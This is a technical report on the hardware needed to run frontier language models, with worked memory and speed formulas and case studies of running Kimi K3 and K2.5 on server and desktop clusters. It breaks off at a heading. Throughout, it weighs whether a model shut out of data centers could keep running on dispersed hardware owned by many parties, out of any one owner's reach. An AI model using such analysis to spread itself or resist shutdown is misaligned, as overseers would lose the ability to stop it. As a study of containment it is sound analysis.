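# The hardware a frontier AI model needs to keep running, and how widely it can be dispersed

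## What running a large model requires

A large language model is a computer program built around a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values developers set during training. To run the finished model, a computer turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and turns the result back into text. Small models can run on a phone. The most capable ones have a trillion weights or more, and companies mostly run them in large data centers on accelerators, which are processors built for AI arithmetic with fast memory attached. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators.

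Whoever controls those data centers can stop the models inside them. If a company or government closed a few large data centers to one model, we can largely work out with simple arithmetic whether the model could keep running on other hardware, how well it would run, and how many sessions (separate conversations or automated tasks) it could handle at once. The arithmetic depends on how much memory the other hardware has and how fast its processors can read that memory.

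### From prompt to answer

To run a model, a computer first copies the weights from storage into memory, where they stay unchanged for as long as the model is in service. It then processes each request in two phases, prefill and decode. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains why the two phases put such different demands on a chip.

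In prefill, software splits the user's text into tokens, each a word or part of one, and the accelerator processes them all in parallel. For each token, it stores intermediate results called keys and values in the KV cache, for use in processing later tokens. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) likens this cache to a private notebook for each session. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, so the processor's calculating speed usually determines how long it takes.

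Decode produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the previous one, so the accelerator cannot compute a whole answer in parallel. For every token, it fetches weights from memory again, along with the session's entire KV cache, and does little arithmetic with each number it fetches. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the arithmetic units sit idle for much of that time. Decode is therefore limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a processor can read from its memory. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the calculating speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

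### Why idle weights still take up memory

A dense model uses all of its weights for every token. Most of today's largest models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which most layers contain many small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores.

One example is Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It is open-weight, which means that anyone can download the weights. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the model has 1.04 trillion parameters in 61 layers. All but one of those layers have 384 experts, of which each token uses eight, plus one more expert that every token uses. Each token uses 32.6 billion parameters in total, called the active parameters, or about 3% of the model.

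This design reduces arithmetic and memory reads, but not the amount of memory the model needs. The router selects experts separately for each token in each layer, so the next token may need any of them, and the system has to keep them all accessible, as *MoE-CORE* (2026) explains. In an experiment in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026), removing a quarter of a model's experts cut the memory it needed by roughly a quarter but left the time per token essentially unchanged, because each token still passed through the same number of experts.

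### Three formulas and an example

Three formulas cover most of what follows. The first gives the memory for the weights:

W = P × b ÷ 8

Here W is the memory in bytes, P is the number of parameters and b is the number of bits that store each parameter; a byte has eight bits. A model like Kimi K2, rounded to 1 trillion parameters with 32 billion active, needs 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for trained weights. At 4 bits it needs 500 gigabytes (GB). Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantization, and it can reduce the model's quality. Real files are slightly larger than the formula gives. *HyPAIC* (Ha, Rhee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the memory maker SK hynix, lists 562.5 GB for the closely related Kimi K2.5 in Nvidia's 4-bit format. That is 4.5 bits per parameter, because the format also stores scaling factors. The study also cites outside estimates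 of up to 3.5 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.3 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Neither company has released its weights, so these are guesses, but at 4 bits they would mean about 1.8 and 2.7 TB.

The second formula gives the size of the KV cache:

K = k × n × s

The cache takes up K = k × n × s bytes, where k is the number of bytes the model stores per token, n is the length of each session's text in tokens (input and output together) and s is the number of sessions, all assumed to have texts of the same length. The value of k depends heavily on the model's design. In a conventional model, it is 2 × the number of layers × the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) × the numbers per head × the bytes per number, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. For Llama-3-70B, a dense model from Meta, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026)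 calculates k as 327,680 bytes. One session with 128,000 tokens, the length of a long book, therefore needs 42 GB, and one with a million tokens needs 328 GB.

Newer designs have made k much smaller. DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compresses keys and values into a much shorter list of numbers. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives the compressed size as 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, one fifty-seventh of the uncompressed size. Over 61 layers, that makes about 70 kilobytes per token, which is also the whole-model figure reported in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Kimi K2 has the same number of layers and a similar attention design, so 70 kilobytes is a reasonable value for the example too. A session of 128,000 tokens then adds 9 GB to the 500 GB of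 weights, and thirty-two such sessions add nearly 290 GB.

The third formula gives a ceiling on the speed of a single session:

v = B ÷ R

v is the speed in tokens per second, B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second and R is the number of bytes the processor has to read for each token. At 4 bits, 32 billion active parameters come to 16 GB. Ha and colleagues list two desktop computers built for AI, Nvidia's DGX Spark and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo, with bandwidths of 273 and 256 GB per second. At a round 250 GB per second the ceiling is about 16 tokens per second. A current data-center accelerator has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory that each deliver about 1 TB per second, or 8 TB per second in all, and there the ceiling is 500. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take about a minute at the lower speed and two seconds at the higher one. For comparison, Ha and colleagues take 50 tokens per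 second as the mark of a smooth interactive session.

Long texts lower both ceilings because the processor also rereads the cache. With 128,000 tokens in the session, R rises from 16 to 25 GB and the ceilings fall to 10 and 320 tokens per second. Higher precision also slows the model. At 16 bits, it would read 64 GB per token and run at a quarter of the speed. A dense model with a trillion parameters would have to read all 500 GB for each token, so on the desktop's memory it would produce one token every two seconds. The mixture-of-experts design is a large part of why running a model of this size on modest hardware is conceivable.

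The weights could stay on a disk, but each token would then take four seconds at 4 GB per second, Ma and Patterson's ballpark figure for a flash storage card.

These ceilings are approximate, and real speeds can be lower or higher. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), a study from the research group Epoch AI, assumes that real accelerators sustain about 75% of their nominal bandwidth, which lowers the speed. Speculative decoding can raise it by producing more than one token per pass. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together. Erdil estimates that this can roughly double the speed of a dense model. The gain may be smaller for a mixture of experts, because the drafted tokens use different experts and the processor has to load every expert that any of them needs (*MoE-Spec*, 2026).

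### Many sessions on one copy of the weights

So far this section has described a single session, but a data center almost never runs a large model for just one. The weights are the same for every user, so one copy in memory can serve many sessions. At each decode step, the accelerator reads each block of weights once and applies it to the next token of every session in the batch. Only the KV cache is separate for each session. For a dense model, a hundred sessions therefore require hardly more reading from memory than one. As the batch grows, the arithmetic eventually takes as long as the reading. By Erdil's formula, this happens at about 300 sessions for 16-bit weights on an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center GPU.

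A mixture of experts gains more slowly, since different sessions need different experts. If the router spreads tokens evenly and independently, the share of experts that a step has to read is

1 − (1 − 1/r)^s

where r is the number of experts divided by the number each token uses (384 ÷ 8 = 48 for Kimi K2) and s is again the number of sessions. Routing in real models is less even than that, so the result is an approximation. The table applies it to the example model at 4 bits, on hardware with a total bandwidth of 8 TB per second and with texts short enough to ignore the cache.

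| Sessions at once | Share of experts read per step | Data read per step | Ceiling per session (tokens per second) | Ceiling for all sessions together (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16 GB | 500 | 500 |
| 32 | 49% | about 250 GB | about 32 | about 1,000 |
| 200 | 99% | about 500 GB | about 16 | about 3,200 |

Running 200 sessions at once instead of one multiplies total output by six but cuts each user's speed to a thirtieth. Data center operators accept this and recover the speed by spreading the model over many accelerators. Hardware with slow memory has much less output to share. At 250 GB per second, 32 sessions would get about one token per second each, so such hardware suits one user or a few. If a model were driven out of data centers, the number of sessions it could serve would fall well before it became unable to run.

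### When one processor is not enough

An accelerator with eight stacks of fast memory holds 288 GB at 36 GB per stack, the size Ha and colleagues use for comparison, so even the 4-bit version of the example model needs at least two accelerators. The desktop machines have only 128 GB each. On either kind of hardware, the model must be split across processors, which then have to exchange results for every token.

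*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia, distinguishes two ways to split a model across processors. In tensor parallelism, each processor holds a slice of every layer, and all of them work on the same token at once. Their combined bandwidth makes a single session faster, but they have to combine their partial results several times per layer. In pipeline parallelism, each processor holds a run of complete layers and passes its result on to the next. This requires far fewer exchanges but does not speed up a single session, because only one processor is reading weights for that session at any moment.

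Whether tensor or pipeline parallelism is practical depends on the delay on the link. Davies and colleagues count three exchanges per layer for tensor parallelism, or 183 per token for 61 layers. At the 1.5 microseconds per exchange they assume for a large group of chips, these take about 0.3 milliseconds, a tolerable addition to the 2 milliseconds needed to read 16 GB at 8 TB per second. If the processors were in different cities, with a delay of, say, 20 milliseconds per exchange, the same 183 exchanges would take 3.7 seconds per token. A pipeline over four sites would need only four hand-offs per token, including the return of each new token to the first site, which would take 80 milliseconds. With desktop-class memory at each site, reading the weights would take another 64 milliseconds, so the session would run at about 7 tokens per second before any other losses.

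The capacity of these links matters as well as their delay, especially when operators place different experts on different processors and serve many sessions. Zhao and colleagues consider a case where each device handles 32 tokens at a time and every token travels to nine experts and back in each of 61 layers. Over a network link of 50 GB per second, the traffic alone limits each session to 67 tokens per second. Over the 900 GB per second links inside one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, the limit is about 1,200. Both limits are theoretical, but the ratio between them explains why companies pay for racks of tightly connected accelerators, even though the same chips could hold the same weights if they were scattered.

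### Minimum footprint and serving footprint

There are two sensible measures of how much hardware a model needs, and people often confuse them. The minimum footprint is the least hardware that can hold the model and run one session at a stated speed. The serving footprint is the hardware an operator uses to serve many sessions at an economical cost and speed.

Serving many users at once can take two or more times as much memory as running the model at all. Davies and colleagues calculate that Llama-3.1-405B, a large dense model, needs at least 385 GB to run and 881 GB to serve 32 users with 64,000 tokens each. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache, so its memory requirement rises much less, from 629 GB for one user to 762 GB for 32, even with long texts.

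The minimum footprint is enough to keep a model running, but getting a lot of work out of it quickly and cheaply takes the larger serving footprint. DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits takes 671 GB, which fits on nine H100s with 80 GB each. In Erdil's economic model, the efficient set-up uses 54 H100s to run 247 sessions in a batch, each at 116 tokens per second. That is six times the hardware a single session needs, but only about a fifth of a GPU per session. Zhao and colleagues mention that the complete model also runs at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server with one consumer GPU, costing about $10,000.

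### Machines, sites and owners

A "dispersed" model may run on many machines, at many sites, or on hardware that belongs to many owners. These vary independently. A single rack in a data center already holds many machines. A cloud company with buildings in ten countries has some protection against a fire or a local power cut, but it can still shut down all its models with one decision. Dispersal across owners is the only kind that removes a single owner's power to switch the model off.

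Vitalik Buterin's *The meaning of decentralization* (2017) makes a similar distinction for blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. It separates the number of physical computers in a system from the number of people or organizations that control them. One of its examples also shows why sites should be counted separately. If 70% of the computers that maintain a currency are in one country, that country's government can seize them, no matter how many people own them.

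Data centers are often run by companies based in another country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operate 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among the projects with reported AI uses. These shares are rough because the dataset relies on public information up to 2024 and has no identified operator for about a third of the value. A government's legal claim on an operator also doesn't always give it control. Still, a model running in a dozen of these countries might depend on a handful of companies that answer to one government. A government may also be able to restrict a closed model through the company that owns its weights. In mid-2026 the US government lifted restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after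 a dispute that lasted weeks, according to CBS News (2026) in *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

Having many owners doesn't protect a model from being stopped if each holds only a piece of it. Buterin suggests testing a system by cutting it in half and seeing whether both halves keep working. A model whose layers are divided among ten owners, without spares, fails this test, and any owner can stop it by leaving. It would pass if each owner had a complete copy and the hardware to run it, but each would then have to afford the minimum hardware footprint alone.

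## Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in the data center

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders cannot say exactly how much hardware one copy needs. The best-documented substitute is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026 and released as open weights on July 27. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot called it the largest open-weight system in the world. Several other teams have since published how they run it and at what speed.

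### How the model is built

According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the model has 93 layers, and all but one contain 896 experts. In each of these layers, a router picks 16 experts for each token, and two more "shared" experts process every token. As a result, 104 billion parameters are active for each token, just under 4% of the model.

The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded Kimi K3's files and measured 1,561 GB, more than the 1,400 GB that 2.8 trillion parameters would take up at 4 bits each. The configuration details in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* account for the difference. Moonshot stores only the routed experts at 4 bits, and each group of 32 parameters shares a scaling factor, which raises the average to about 4.25 bits per parameter. Each routed expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, so 896 experts in each of 92 layers hold 2.72 trillion parameters and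 take up 1,446 GB. The remaining 115 GB or so would hold about 57 billion parameters at 16 bits, which make up the attention layers, the shared experts and a few smaller parts.

Those 57 billion parameters are a small share of the file, but the model uses nearly all of them for every token. To produce one token for one session, it therefore has to read about 26 GB of routed experts and 110 GB of everything else. The total, about 136 GB, is well over twice the 52 GB that 104 billion parameters would take at a uniform 4 bits. A desktop computer whose memory delivers 250 GB per second would produce fewer than two tokens per second, unless someone compressed the other parts too.

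Kimi K3 needs less memory for long texts. In 69 of its layers, a mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention keeps a fixed-size summary of the session and overwrites it with each new token. Only the other 24 layers keep a growing KV cache. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, written by the team behind the open-source serving program SGLang, reports that this cache takes about 27 KB per token, compared with 70 KB for a design like Kimi K2's. The fixed summary takes 54 MB on each of eight accelerators, or about 0.43 GB per session. In sessions under roughly 10,000 tokens, the summary takes more memory than it saves. At a million tokens, a session needs 28 GB instead of 70 GB.

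### How close it comes to the frontier

Moonshot AI said in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model's overall performance still trailed that of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest closed models. The table gives selected scores from the later model card.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
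| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| FrontierSWE | Very difficult software engineering | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| SWE-Marathon | Very long software projects | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| HLE-Full, without tools | Expert questions in many fields | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
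| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a desktop computer | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo rating) | Professional work | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 |

Moonshot ran many of these tests itself, often with its own agent software, and took other scores from public leaderboards. Kimi K3's lead on SWE-Marathon is doubtful because Fable 5 triggered a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered Fable 5's score. Kimi K3 trails both rivals in the GDPval ratings, which come from an outside company, Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the top four models on the same company's general index on September 1 were closed and the next four were open.

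The closed labs have released newer models since, so Kimi K3 can represent only the frontier of mid-2026, and perhaps only in ability. If the outside estimates for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are roughly right, those models need more memory than the figures below show for Kimi K3.

### The smallest setup

The developers of vLLM, another open-source serving program, worked with Moonshot to support the model from the day of its release. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives the minimum as one server with eight Nvidia B300 accelerators, which have 288 GB of memory each. It also lists 16 of the older B200s as a supported setup. The later deployment guide, vLLM's *Kimi K3*, calls for at least eight GB300s, which are the same chips in a rack with Nvidia's own central processors, or eight AMD MI350-series accelerators. It recommends several servers for production traffic.

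The memory figures are consistent with the minimum. The GPU rental company Spheron calculates that eight B300s, with 2,304 GB of memory, have 743 GB free after loading the weights. Eight B200s have 1,536 GB, about 25 GB too little to hold the weights. The weights alone would fit on six B300s, but B300 servers usually come with eight.

Operators without the newest chips can run the model on a larger number of older ones. SGLang's *Kimi K3* lists configurations for 16 Nvidia H200s, 32 H100s and 32 of Huawei's Ascend cards, although the developers had finished verifying only two of their configurations, both for a single B300 server. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s in four servers for $64 an hour. The system was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started and kept the full one-million-token limit on text length.

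Renting a full copy at $64 an hour costs about $560,000 a year. A mid-sized company could afford that, but it makes no economic sense for one user. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so $64 would buy about 4.3 million tokens from its service. Ignoring input charges, a rented copy would have to generate about 1,200 tokens per second around the clock to match that price.

Copies of Kimi K3 are already spread across several owners. The SGLang team says Google Cloud, DigitalOcean, Nebius, fal, RunPod, DeepInfra and GMI Cloud serve the model with its software. Moonshot cannot recall the weights from any of them, and each can shut down only its own copies. Closed models are easier to restrict, as the US government showed with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos a month before K3's launch. But most of K3's hosts are American companies, and all of them run data centers or rent space in them,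 so a single government could still reach many of the copies.

### Measured speeds

For a single session without a draft model, the SGLang team measured about 113 tokens per second, probably on eight GB300s, which it used in other tests. The vLLM team measured 111 on eight GB300s and 118 on sixteen.

These speeds are far below what memory bandwidth would allow. Eight accelerators at 8 TB per second could read the necessary 136 GB about 470 times a second. The SGLang developers found that delays were limiting the speed. Each token passes through 93 attention layers and 92 expert layers in sequence, and the processors launch hundreds of small programs and repeatedly wait for one another's results. The developers raised the speed from 44 to 113 tokens per second by merging these steps and speeding up the exchanges between chips. vLLM's figures suggest the same cause, since doubling the hardware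 made a session only 6% faster.

Speculative decoding helps much more. With a draft model, SGLang reached about 423 tokens per second, and vLLM reached 331 on eight accelerators and 370 on sixteen. The gain depends on how predictable the text is, and these speeds come from predictable text. In vLLM's tests, the large model accepted about 4.7 tokens per step in coding and similar tasks but only 2.6 in creative writing.

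To serve many users, operators often run prefill and decode on separate groups of accelerators. SGLang's best result with this setup used two groups of eight for prefill and two for decode, and processed 2,633 tokens per second per GPU. That is total throughput, so it probably includes input tokens, which are much faster to process. If the test used eight input tokens for each output token, as some of the team's other tests did, the system generated fewer than 300 tokens per second per GPU. The team could raise the speed for each user to 86 tokens per second by giving more of the hardware to decode, but this reduced total throughput.

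A test with recorded coding-agent sessions, which often run to 100,000 tokens or more, is closer to how people now use such models. On eight GB300s, SGLang served 48 sessions at once and generated 541 tokens per second in total, or about 11 per session. When each accelerator instead kept its own full copy of the cache, memory ran out and throughput collapsed at 16 sessions.

### Why Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators

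Moonshot advises operators to use at least 64 accelerators on one fast network, eight times vLLM's minimum. Moonshot's stated reason is efficiency, since a larger group of tightly linked chips serves the model more cheaply.

The number of experts is part of the explanation. Each token goes to 16 of the 896 experts, so an average expert receives one token per step for every 56 sessions. SGLang's configurations for one B300 server allow between 60 and 101 sessions at once. With 100 sessions, the formula from the previous section implies that the server reads about 84% of the experts at each step. The average expert processes fewer than two tokens, so the accelerators do very little arithmetic for the amount of the model they read. Giving each expert 50 tokens per step would take 2,800 sessions, far more than one server has memory for.

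As a system grows, the memory left for sessions increases faster than the number of chips, because the chips share one copy of the weights. If the software can use 90% of the memory, a common setting, eight B300s have about 510 GB left for sessions after loading the weights. Sixty-four B300s have about 15,000 GB left, nearly thirty times as much.

The fast network matters because the experts are then spread across many chips. For each token, the system sends 3,584 numbers to each of 16 experts and gets as many back, in each of 92 layers. At one byte per number sent and two per number returned, that is up to 16 MB per token. For an accelerator handling 40 sessions, this traffic takes about 13 milliseconds per step over a 50 GB per second network link, but less than one millisecond at 900 GB per second. Nvidia gives the same reason for the fast network inside its racks, which connects all 72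 GPUs at a combined 130 TB per second.

The recommendation to use 64 chips is about cost, and operators can serve the model commercially with fewer. Nvidia's serving recipes for Kimi K3 include systems with 16 GB300s, 32 H200s or 48 GB200s.

### How many long sessions fit

A system of 64 accelerators with 288 GB each has 18,432 GB of memory, of which the software can use 90%, or about 16,590 GB. One copy of the weights leaves 15,030 GB for sessions of 200,000 tokens each, a plausible length for an agent that has been working on a software project for some time.

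Each token adds 576 two-byte numbers to a session's cache in each of 24 layers, or 27,648 bytes in total. For 200,000 tokens, that is 5.5 GB. The fixed summary adds 0.43 GB, so a session takes almost 6 GB, and about 2,500 sessions fit.

That number assumes the operator divides the weights and caches evenly over all 64 accelerators without duplicating anything. Real systems duplicate a good deal, as the table shows. Each row differs from the basic case only as described.

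| Arrangement | Memory per session | Sessions of 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case: one copy of everything, evenly divided | 6.0 GB | about 2,500 |
| Cache stored at 8 bits instead of 16 | 3.2 GB | about 4,700 |
| Five copies of the fixed summary, so that sessions can reuse earlier text | 7.7 GB | about 1,950 |
| Attention weights (72 GB) copied to every accelerator | 6.0 GB | about 1,750 |
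| Eight separate servers, each with its own weights and an evenly divided cache | measured total | about 490 |
| Eight separate servers, with the full cache copied to every accelerator | measured total | about 56 |

The last two rows use the SGLang team's figures for eight GB300s, which had room for 12.2 million cached tokens when the team divided the cache among them and 1.5 million when it copied the cache to each one. These are the most reliable numbers in the table, because they come from a working system that needs no network between servers. The higher numbers are upper limits. SGLang's developers had not yet completed a full serving test of their large configurations with the final weights, and 8-bit caches may reduce accuracy.

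Memory capacity is only one limit on the number of sessions. With 2,500 sessions loaded, each accelerator has to read about 259 GB at every step, which takes 32 milliseconds at 8 TB per second. Without a draft model, no session could then run faster than 31 tokens per second, and the measured 11 tokens per second for coding agents suggests that the real speed would be lower. If half the accelerators did only prefill, as in SGLang's best-performing arrangement, the number of sessions generating text at any moment would fall by about half. But agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish, and the system can move their caches to ordinary memory in the meantime, which frees space for other sessions. One rack-sized system can probably handle between several hundred and two thousand long sessions.

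### Power, failures and upkeep

Nvidia rates its eight-accelerator DGX B300 server at about 14 kilowatts, roughly the average consumption of a dozen American homes, and fans can cool it. A rack of 72 accelerators from the same generation draws around 130 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Many ordinary server rooms could power the single server after some electrical work, but very few could support the rack. Serving Kimi K3 efficiently therefore depends much more on specialized buildings than running it on the minimum hardware does.

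Accelerators fail often enough to matter at this scale. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of hardware. At the same rate, a system with 64 accelerators would stop about once a month, and a server with eight about once every nine months. The rate may be higher or lower with newer chips and the lighter demands of running a finished model.

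When the accelerators share every layer, the loss of one stops the whole group. A 72-GPU rack that runs the model on 64 GPUs has eight spares, and Hyperstack's eleven-minute start suggests that the model could be running again quickly. Restoring the sessions would take longer. Unless the operator has saved copies of their caches elsewhere, the software has to process all the text again, and 2,500 sessions of 200,000 tokens come to 500 million tokens. At SGLang's fastest measured prefill speed, 4,550 tokens per second per GPU on GB200s, 64 accelerators would need about half an hour, and texts longer than those in that test are slower to process. Eight separate servers fit fewer sessions, but a fault in one would leave the other seven running.

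The operator also needs people who can replace parts and maintain the software. vLLM's deployment guide requires recent drivers and warns that one wrong setting on AMD hardware can corrupt the model's output without producing an error. Once a configuration works, though, it doesn't need further updates. A single server with a steady power supply could plausibly run unattended for months.

### Are open flagships becoming harder to host?

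The largest open models have grown quickly. Kimi K2 had 1.04 trillion parameters in July 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion, 95 billion of them active, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. At 8 bits per parameter, the precision Nvidia used in its first published tests, Qwen3.8 takes up 2,400 GB and does not fit on eight B300s, although a 4-bit version would fit.

The French company Mistral AI has grown its models more slowly. Its Large 3 model has 675 billion parameters, and Large 4, released in October 2026, has about a trillion. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, puts Large 4's active parameters at 49 billion, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, gives 52 billion.

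| Model | Parameters | Small setups that developers list |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (8-bit) | 1.04 trillion | 16 H200s |
| Kimi K2.6 (4-bit) | 1 trillion | 8 H200s or 4 B200s |
| Kimi K3 (mostly 4-bit) | 2.8 trillion | 16 H200s or 8 B300s |
| Mistral Large 4 (quantized) | 1 trillion | 4 B200s or B300s |

The *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* gives the figure for Kimi K2, and vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* and Nvidia's *Kimi-K2.6* give those for its successor. Moonshot's successive flagships needed 16 H200s, then eight, then 16 again. The parameter count nearly tripled in a year, but Moonshot halved the bits for most parameters, so the total size of the weights grew by only about half. Operators who bought the newest chips even went from needing two servers to needing one. Moonshot cannot repeat this reduction many times, because most parameters already use only 4 bits. If open flagships keep growing at the same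 pace, the minimum hardware they need will probably start to grow as fast as their parameter counts, offset only by larger memories on new accelerators.

The largest open model is not always the best, however. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer test of coding agents, Mistral Large 4 scored 41% and Kimi K3 only 21%, according to a chart from Mistral that Stanciuc reproduces. Mistral chose the comparison, and its model is three months newer. Moonshot has also launched an upgraded model with stronger coding skills, as China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported in late October. Still, Mistral's model did better at one of the tasks Moonshot had emphasized most, with little more than a third of Kimi K3's parameters and half as many accelerators.

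A more extreme example followed in November. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, that came first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks among the open models its developers tested. At 4 bits, its weights would take about 190 GB and fit on a single B300. Other open models were well ahead of it on research-level physics and factual knowledge. The minimum hardware needed to run a leading open model therefore seems to be shrinking for coding and agent work, but operators may still need the larger models for the widest range of knowledge and the hardest scientific problems.

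## Kimi K2.5 on desktop machines, and what compression costs

The smallest listed setups for Kimi K3 are still servers full of data-center accelerators. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, has about a trillion parameters. Moonshot AI released it in January 2026, and a month later AMD was running it on four desktop computers.

K2.5 was a strong model for its time. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models, reports in its guide *Kimi K2.5* that the model scored 76.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where K2.5 scored 50.8% and Opus 4.5 scored 59.3%. Those scores are for the original model. AMD's desktops ran a compressed copy, and it is harder to establish how much the compression matters than how fast the copy ran.

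### Four linked desktops

AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) describes a cluster of four Framework Desktops, small computers built around AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip. Each has 128 GB of memory shared by its main and graphics processors. The graphics processor can normally reserve up to 96 GB, but a change to the Linux settings raises the limit to 120 GB, or 480 GB across the cluster. The machines exchange data over 5-gigabit Ethernet. They run llama.cpp, a free program for using language models on ordinary hardware, which divides the model's layers among the machines.

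The model file takes up 375 GB, or about 2.9 bits per parameter. The cluster generated 9.45 tokens per second with little text in the session and 8.3 with 8,192 tokens.

The bandwidth formula gives a ceiling of about 22 tokens per second, more than twice the measured speed. At 2.9 bits per parameter, K2.5's roughly 32 billion active parameters require reading about 12 GB for each token. AMD's chip reads about 256 GB per second, and splitting the layers into a pipeline does not speed up a single session.

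The gap probably arises mainly because the chips fall short of their nominal bandwidth, some parts of the model use more than 2.9 bits, and the processors need time to unpack the compressed weights. The network is probably not the main cause, because a hand-off between machines sends only about 7,000 numbers. That takes roughly a twentieth of a millisecond plus a short delay, while a whole token takes 106 milliseconds.

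Faster links would allow tensor parallelism instead. *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) reports that Kimi K2 ran at 5 tokens per second over a standard connection between Apple desktops, and at 25 when the machines could read each other's memory directly over Thunderbolt 5. Another user got 20.1 tokens per second from a later trillion-parameter Kimi model on two Mac Studios (Hugging Face, *MLX g32 bf16 conversion for TP=2 Mac Studios @20.1 tok/s average*). That version repackages Moonshot's own 4-bit weights without compressing them further, so it should lose almost no quality.

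### A workstation with discontinued memory

A Reddit user known as APFrisco described running K2.5 on a single computer, in a post that DEV Community dates to May 12, 2026. The machine relied on Optane, a type of memory that Intel has discontinued. Optane is slower than ordinary memory but much faster than a solid-state drive, and it is cheap second-hand.

Tom's Hardware's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks* describes a machine with six Optane modules totaling 768 GB, plus 192 GB of ordinary DDR4 memory that cached the most frequently used data. It also had an older Intel Xeon processor and a GeForce RTX 3060, a modest gaming card with 12 GB of memory. The machine fit in a home-theater case with an 850-watt power supply and generated about 4 tokens per second.

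That speed is close to what the hardware allows. Six channels of this DDR4 memory deliver up to 128 GB per second. Tom's Hardware describes Optane as two to three times slower. If that ratio holds for bandwidth, Optane would deliver roughly 43 to 64 GB per second. At 4 bits per parameter, K2.5 reads about 16 GB per token, so Optane alone would allow 2.7 to 4 tokens per second, and the cache would raise that slightly.

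### Offloading

The Optane machine uses offloading, which keeps part of a model outside the graphics card's fast memory. A mixture-of-experts model splits naturally into the parts that every token uses, which go on the graphics card, and the routed experts, which go in the computer's ordinary memory. The routed experts make up most of the file, and the main processor does their calculations. Unsloth expects about 10 tokens per second from a 240 GB version of K2.5 on a computer with 256 GB of memory and one 24 GB graphics card.

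A dense model gains much less from offloading, because the slow memory would have to deliver most of the file for every token. A mixture of experts loses some of this advantage when several sessions run at once.

If ordinary memory is too small as well, the experts can stay on a solid-state drive. Willison (2026) mentions a user who ran K2.5 this way on a MacBook Pro with 96 GB of memory. The developers of a program called WASTE ran Kimi K3 on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB. They explain in a Hugging Face post that the program keeps about 27 GB of weights in memory and fetches the experts from the drive as each token needs them.

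K3 needs about 17 GB of expert data per token. The laptop's drive delivers 12.8 GB per second, so reading the data takes about 1.3 seconds. Calculation and other delays bring the total to three seconds per token, or about 0.33 tokens per second. With an external USB drive, a token took 13 seconds. Keeping recently used experts in memory helps only a little, because consecutive tokens mostly use different experts. In a smaller Kimi model, consecutive tokens shared about a third of their experts, and the developers expect less overlap in K3.

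### Kimi K3 on four Mac Studios

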